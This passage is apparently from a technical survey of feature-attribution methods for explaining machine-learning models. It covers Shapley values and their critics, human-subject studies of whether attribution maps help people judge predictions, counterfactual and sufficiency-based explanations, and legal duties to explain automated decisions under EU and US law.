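Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are meant to account for a difference from a reference, not to describe how the score responds to small changes, so one could also object to the choice of tasks. This is a fair defence of the definitions, but people do use complete attributions to predict the effects of changes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

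The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't strictly cover that analysis, in which a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can have a Shapley value of 0 if it improves the result alongside some criteria and worsens it alongside others.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Even an exact gradient may reveal little about the model away from the explained input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows what kind of function the model is and what it predicts for one input. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can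 fit random labels.

If an auditor knows only that the fraud score is a differentiable function, learning that its gradient at that payment is (2, 12, 6) rules out only the functions with a different gradient there. The remaining functions can take almost any values at other payments, so the explanation isn't informative. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth.

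Gradients become informative if the auditor also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the trees are shallow. Alternatively, the developer could certify that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models provide no tangible information without such guarantees. Their conclusion depends on a strict definition, under which an explanation is informative only if it simplifies the whole set of possible models. An auditor who only wants to know whether a very small increase in distance would raise the score can learn that from the gradient.

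### Attributions after retraining

Two runs of LIME can differ because of sampling noise, but even exact attributions can change when a developer retrains a model. In the earlier example with a copied column, one training run might produce 2·x1 + 6·x2 and another 2·x1 + 6·x3. The two models score every payment in the data identically, but at (1, 1, 1) the marginal Shapley values are (1, 3, 0) for the first and (1, 0, 3) for the second, and each attribution is correct for its own model.

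In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Caraker and colleagues argue that when features are correlated, no global ranking can be at once faithful to every trained model, stable under retraining and "complete", by which they mean that it ranks every pair of features. Global rankings order features by their average importance over a dataset, so the result does not directly concern attributions for single predictions.

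If two features are interchangeable, some training runs will produce models that rely more on one, and other runs will produce models that rely more on the other. A single fixed ranking of the two will therefore be wrong for some of the models, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. That check supports their deductions but not the assumptions behind their more detailed predictions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the decision trees split on it.

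To fix this, they average the importance values over at least 25 models, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a bank that has to explain one model's decision still needs an attribution for that model.

Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately alter attributions while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

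## Do attributions help people judge predictions?

Even a faithful attribution is useful only if it helps people do something. Researchers test this by giving participants a task and comparing those who see attributions with those who see only the model's predictions. Some experiments add a group that sees sham maps, made without the model, because any picture might make people pay more attention. Most of the experiments described here date from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers or models for tabular data, so they provide little evidence about language models.

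### Predicting what the model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn how a classifier behaves. Each person studied 15 images with the classifier's predictions, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its output for seven new images shown without attribution maps, so they had to apply what they had learned.

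The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. The second distinguished two families of leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifiers were wrong on half of the examples, so knowing the animals did not help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight groups, averaged over the three rounds.

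| Shown during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Sham map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for the huskies, where a map that highlights snow almost reveals the rule. The gradient and SmoothGrad raised it by about 10 points for the leaves. No method made a significant difference for the foxes.

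Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show where the relevant evidence is, but not what it is. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. In their data, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is plausible but relies on only three datasets. They also found that good scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods would help people.

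*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports an experiment in which 173 participants guessed a text classifier's predictions for reviews, then edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations improved the guesses, but seeing the coefficients of a logistic regression helped participants lower its confidence. A coefficient shows which way the score will move if someone deletes a word, while predicting the output requires adding up the effects of all the words.

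### Noticing wrong predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, a sham map of the most prominent object, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The classifier had labelled one third of the images correctly and another third incorrectly. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make the classifier fail; these are called adversarial images. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

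| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Sham map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Three training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the maps made little difference, while the training images raised accuracy by almost 4 points. On dog breeds, both Extremal Perturbations and the training images made people significantly worse at the task.

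Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, using the proportions of easy and hard images in the original dataset. Automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw maps reached about 87–89%. But accuracy with the sham map was also in this range, so the improvement may have little to do with information about the classifier.

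Expertise didn't obviously change the result. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used training images averaged 76.7%. These groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably.

### Finding a shortcut

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants looked at predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. The table shows their median ratings.

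| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mainly because of its predictions, not its maps. They were less certain about the one that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended it. Because every participant saw maps, the experiment can't show how much the maps affected their judgments.

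Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations and warned only some of the 200 participants about possible shortcuts. Participants without explanations gave a classifier that used a shortcut a median rating of 4. Those with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Only one group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. Its members had been warned and used a concept-based method, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user specifies.

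The paper concludes that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know what to look for. The maps did have some effect, since the one-point difference was statistically significant among participants who weren't warned. But a rating of 3 is neutral and might not stop a company from using the classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps without participants, using X-ray classifiers that they had trained to rely on a hospital tag. The maps usually highlighted the tag, but they often did so for classifiers that didn't use it, too. The maps were unreliable when the shortcut was a blurred background. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Even if a map contains enough information to reveal a shortcut, a person still has to recognise what it means.

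### How data scientists read the plots

In Kaur, Nori and colleagues' *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), 11 data scientists examined an income model trained on census data. Five used SHAP plots, and six used plots of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income spike at that age.

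Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant wrote that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another problem was that two columns contained the same information about education, which made each seem less important than it was. Only three participants noticed. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

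Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as likely as the others to consider it ready for use. Participants who used SHAP answered factual questions about their plots less accurately than those who used the additive model.

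Unlike these two studies, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group without plots in its experiment with 119 practitioners. People with static plots from SHAP or an additive model spent about a fifth as much time on the task as people without them, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools, which they had hoped would encourage more careful thought, required more effort and didn't solve the problem.

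### Faults that attributions did reveal

Attributions have nevertheless helped researchers find real faults. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a classifier that recognised horses. The attributions highlighted a source tag in the corner of some photographs. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier detect a horse.

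The attribution suggested where to look for the fault, and the edited images established it. Fong and Vedaldi had confirmed the chocolate-sauce shortcut in the same way, by hiding the spoon. Adebayo and colleagues turn this kind of test into a score. They take images that the classifier doesn't assign to a class, add the suspected cue, and count how often the prediction changes to that class. They consider a classifier dependent on the cue if the score is above 85%, and rule out dependence if it is below 10%.

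Another test is to show the model the cue alone. In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds. When they showed the network empty backgrounds, it classified 97% of them as the animal that had appeared against that background in training.

Both tests require a cue that someone can name and manipulate, but some shortcuts are harder to isolate. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Differences between scanners could affect a whole X-ray, so a map might not highlight any suspicious object.

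### Making better decisions

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In 2022 and 2023, they asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure using case descriptions and chest X-rays. All participants saw predictions from a standard model and a deliberately biased one, and about half also saw heat maps. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that accuracy, in percentage points.

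| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps should have exposed the biased model. One version predicted age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The University of Michigan describes one patient's map from this version, which highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. With the biased model, the maps improved accuracy by about 2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the maps clearly didn't undo the harm.

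The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

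Results outside imaging are more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attributions helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict patients' risk of low blood oxygen. But in a study of house prices, attributions helped little and sometimes made people less accurate.

### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong outputs. Explanations can encourage this by making the model seem more trustworthy. Nguyen and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found this effect in language tasks. In those tasks, explanations improved accuracy by making people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

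Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. If the model is right 80% of the time, they gain 8 points on its correct answers and lose 2 on its wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 6 points. If the model is right only 40% of the time, they gain 4 and lose 6, so their accuracy falls by 2 points. The same explanation can seem helpful or harmful depending on the test cases, even though it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

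Experiments therefore need to include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants received only correct advice, so any explanation that made them more willing to agree would have improved their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used adversarial dog images, all of which the classifier mislabeled, and found that both attribution maps and training images tended to make people agree with the classifier.

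### Poor presentation or the wrong information?

These disappointing results may reflect poor presentation or training. Many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey couldn't say what the axes of their plots represented, and the simpler additive-model plots led to fewer mistakes. Most participants in the image studies had only a few minutes of practice. In the trial with clinicians, some missed a useful warning in the map of the bones. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour called for better tools to communicate a model's reasons to clinicians.

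The other explanation is that attributions contain the wrong information for some tasks. Suppose a thief and a cardholder on holiday both make a large payment far from home on a busy card. The fraud model receives the same inputs for both payments, (1, 1, 1), so it gives both a score of 8 and the same attribution. Redesigning the plot could not show an analyst which payment is fraudulent. The attribution might prompt the analyst to ask whether the cardholder is travelling, but the answer has to come from outside the model.

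The experiments support each explanation for different tasks. Better training could help people recognise a suspicious cue that a map already shows, such as snow or a hospital tag, and teach them to test it. It is less likely to help with the foxes, where the maps don't show which property of the highlighted region matters. Other kinds of explanation may work better there, such as counterfactual images, which show what would change the prediction. In a randomised comparison of 118 non-experts described in the medical-imaging review, these images led to better understanding than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation.

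## Does an attribution say why the output was produced?

Suppose the cardholder asks why the bank flagged her payment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists three questions that explanations typically address: why the model made a decision, how the decision could have changed, and which inputs mattered most. She might mean any of these, or she might want to know how the model reached its output internally. With the bank's threshold of 4, each question has a different answer.

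| Reading of "why" | Question | Answer for the flagged payment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | What raised the score above that of a reference payment? | Size 2, recent payments 4, distance 2 (Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0, 0)) |
| Change | What would have altered the decision? | Lowering recent payments to about 0.58, or distance to 0.33 |
| Sufficiency | What was enough to fix the decision? | Recent payments and distance together |
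| Mechanism | By what steps did the output arise? | The program computed the two terms, added them and compared the total with 4 |

An attribution directly answers only the question about comparison. For example, Integrated Gradients gives payment size and distance 2 points each, but lowering the payment size never clears the flag because the other two features already score 6.

### Why this payment and not that one?

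The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case, because shared causes don't explain the difference.

Suppose the cardholder asks why the bank flagged this payment but accepted yesterday's, which was just as large and followed as much activity but was made closer to home. Yesterday's payment, at (1, 1, 0.2), scored 3.2. Her question compares two payments that differ only in distance, so there is no credit to divide among features, and occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all assign distance the full 4.8-point difference.

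Merrick and Taly applied this idea to Shapley values in 2020. They recommend choosing reference inputs that express the contrast a person has in mind, and grouping references that give similar attributions instead of averaging over all of them. Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022) also lets the user's goals and knowledge determine which references are relevant. Both proposals make the question more precise. But if the payment differs from the reference in both recent payments and distance, the analyst must still choose how to divide their joint effect.

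### What would have changed the decision?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) links explanation to intervention. On this view, a good explanation shows what would have happened if someone had changed the causes. The formula for the fraud score does this for every possible input, but an attribution reduces the formula to three numbers.

Those three numbers don't determine what would clear the flag. A linear model with the score 2·x1 + 4·x2 + 2·x3 also gives the payment a score of 8 and attributions of (2, 4, 2). Setting distance to 0 lowers the score to 6 in the linear model, which leaves the flag in place, but to 2 in the original model, which clears it. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues generalises this kind of example to small changes in a feature.

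Attributing the yes-or-no decision instead of the score solves only part of the problem. The Shapley values are then (0, 1/2, 1/2), which correctly give payment size no credit. But they would be the same if the joint term were 6·max(x2, x3), even though clearing the flag would then require lowering both features instead of either one.

A counterfactual explanation answers the question about change directly. It finds an input x′ that minimises

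distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 4.

The result depends on how the analyst measures the distance between payments. Counting changed features gives two equally good answers, one that changes recent payments and one that changes the distance feature. Straight-line distance favours small changes to all three features, and the nearest payment that passes is at about (0.90, 0.65, 0.87). This answer includes a change to payment size, even though changing payment size alone would never help.

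Neither measure accounts for what the cardholder can do. She can't undo recent payments, and she may have had to travel. A useful counterfactual therefore also needs constraints on which features can change and which combinations are realistic.

### What was enough to fix the decision?

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Researchers in formal explainability call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, and they call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. The only minimal sufficient set for the flagged payment consists of recent payments and distance, so payment size is irrelevant to the decision.

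This definition is stricter than the test used to find sufficient regions by masking images. That test replaces the rest of the image with one kind of fill, such as blur, while a sufficient set must guarantee the decision for every possible fill.

An algorithm can find a minimal sufficient set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn. It leaves a feature out if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. Each check is quick for a decision tree, but for many other models it requires a logical solver and can take a long time.

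Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. A feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal set of changes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use this connection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* to prove that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal set of changes. They count changed features rather than measuring straight-line distance, so their result doesn't conflict with the small change in payment size above.

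The requirement to cover every value can also make a feature relevant because of values that never occur. Suppose the bank's program exempts payments of exactly zero. Payment size then becomes relevant to every flagged payment, although no one makes zero payments and no real decision has changed. Analysts can avoid this by considering only realistic inputs, but they then have to decide which inputs are realistic.

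### Do Shapley values mislead about relevance?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that people expect an attribution to identify the features that matter to a prediction, and that Shapley values can fail to do so even when computed exactly. They first argued this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023).

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs, which we can picture as an alarm with a switch and three sensors. When x1 = 0, the alarm is on and sounds if exactly one sensor is triggered. At (0, 0, 0, 0), it is on but silent.

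When none of the three sensors is triggered, the alarm stays silent whether it is on or off. All three are needed to guarantee this, because triggering any one sensor would make the alarm sound. The switch is therefore irrelevant. But if unknown inputs are averaged over all their possible values, the Shapley value is 0.172 for the switch and −0.120 for each sensor, so the only irrelevant feature has the largest attribution.

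Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. The table shows how often they found such problems when they compared attributions by size, ignoring sign. The last column gives their counts divided by the total number of inputs across all the functions.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
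| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The figures for functions look worse than those for individual inputs because a function is counted if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 inputs. Most of the listed functions also don't resemble trained models. But Huang and Marques-Silva found the same problem in two published decision trees, where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 20% and 17% of possible inputs.

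One of these trees diagnoses meningitis. For one patient, knowing age and either vomiting status or area of residence is enough to determine the prediction. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.143. The values for vomiting status and area of residence are only 0.045 each.

### Replies to the argument

The signs of the attributions explain part of the result. Switching the alarm on doubles the average chance that it will sound, from 3/16 to 3/8, so the switch gets a positive value. The untriggered sensors lower that chance, so they get negative values. Someone comparing this output with the average may want to know about both effects. Similarly, a doctor may find it useful to know that the patient's lack of petechiae is evidence against the tree's prediction, even though other features determine it.

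Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because the switch plays no role in keeping the alarm silent or in changing its output. Their objection is correct if the question is about sufficiency or change, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value is wrong when the question is about comparison.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses another example, which is harder to dismiss. A model with two yes-or-no inputs returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, yet the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

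The zero is an average of two opposite effects. If x2 is unknown, learning x1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If x2 is known, learning x1 lowers it from 1.25 to 1. An interaction index would reveal this by giving main effects of 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, and an interaction of −0.5. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.

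Another reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a measure is almost bound to mislead people if it assigns zero to a feature that settles the prediction. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who state that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. But the underlying axiom applies to a feature that never changes the value function, and the alarm's switch does change it. *Null importance* (2026) likewise finds that what a zero Shapley value means depends entirely on the choice of value function.

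The examples therefore refute a common interpretation of Shapley values, not the mathematics. The critics have moved closer to this position. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems to the value function.

### Shapley values based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with

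v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

With this value function, a feature receives 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. For the silent alarm, the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. For the flagged payment, the attribution is (0, 1/2, 1/2), the same as for the yes-or-no decision with the ordinary fixed reference, (0, 0, 0). The two agree because raising a feature never clears a flag, so a set of features that keeps the payment flagged when the others are set to 0 keeps it flagged whatever values the others take.

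Sufficiency-based scores are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a prediction. They also don't measure how far the model's score is from the threshold. They are a better guide to relevance, but they can't replace an attribution of the model's score when the amounts matter.

Another approach computes scores directly from the list of minimal sufficient sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers several ways to do this. One of them, the Holler–Packel index, counts how many sets contain each feature. For the patient above, age appears in both sets and scores 2, while vomiting status and area of residence score 1 each.

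Respecting relevance exactly takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An exact score that is 0 only for irrelevant features would also solve that problem, so it is at least as hard to compute.

Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, can avoid this difficulty by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, but the guarantee then covers only those inputs. In their experiments, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per handwritten digit, and SHAP took 281.

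They also compared the five highest-ranked features from the two tools, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree trained on the iris flower data and 0.00 for a neural network that classified handwritten digits.

 The low overlap shows that the two definitions can rank features very differently. It doesn't show that SHAP estimated its own definition badly.

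### By what steps did the output arise?

Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose one program returns a score of 6 as soon as it finds that the card is busy, and checks the distance only if the card is quiet. For a distant payment on a busy card, this program never reads the distance, while a second program that checks the distance first never reads the card's history.

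Both programs return the same score for every input, so any method that uses only their outputs must give them the same attribution. The Shapley value's equal split, for example, doesn't describe what either program did.

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a network's intermediate values, but it returns one number per input feature, not a description of the steps that produced the output. Finding those steps requires studying and intervening on the network's internal parts. A language model's own explanation of its answer isn't a reliable substitute, because such explanations often omit information that changed the answer.

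### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A program's inputs cause its output, as Janzing and colleagues argued, but they don't necessarily cause the event that the program predicts. For example, a payment made far from the cardholder's home raises the fraud score, but the distance doesn't cause fraud. If a thief used the stolen card near the cardholder's home, the score would be lower, but the payment would still be fraudulent.

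Sarpong and Commey say that most attributions are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This warning is sound for conclusions about the world but too strong for conclusions about the model, because a gradient or an occlusion result measures the effect of changing the model's inputs, however the data arose.

Advising a person requires working out how a real action would change the model's inputs. Suppose a loan model adds 3 points for a higher salary and subtracts 4 for a recent change of job. An applicant who gets a higher salary by changing jobs loses a point overall. We can't tell from the model's score whether the new job makes her more likely to repay the loan.

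### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

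The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or describing every computational step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

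This suggestion fits the question about change better than the question about comparison. A customer could not learn from a list such as (2, 4, 2) which changes to the data would have altered the decision. A company could use attributions to choose which features to discuss, but it would still need to run the model on altered data to support any claim about a different result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's model would probably fall outside this right. An attribution may help identify the main elements of a decision, but it can't show the system's role, such as whether an employee reviewed the score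 or simply followed it.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. It also warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the methods' accuracy. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents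 in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

The official commentary on Regulation B is closer to the comparison reading. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts methods such as choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who barely passed.

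The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Repayment history | 30 | 40 | 42 |

If the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, the main reason is repayment history, with a gap of 10 points versus 2 for income. If the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason is income, with a gap of 15 points versus 12 for repayment history.

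For a scorecard that adds up points, these gaps equal, apart from their sign, the marginal Shapley values with the corresponding group as the reference. For a model with interactions, the lender also has to choose how to divide joint effects, and the commentary's two methods don't specify how.
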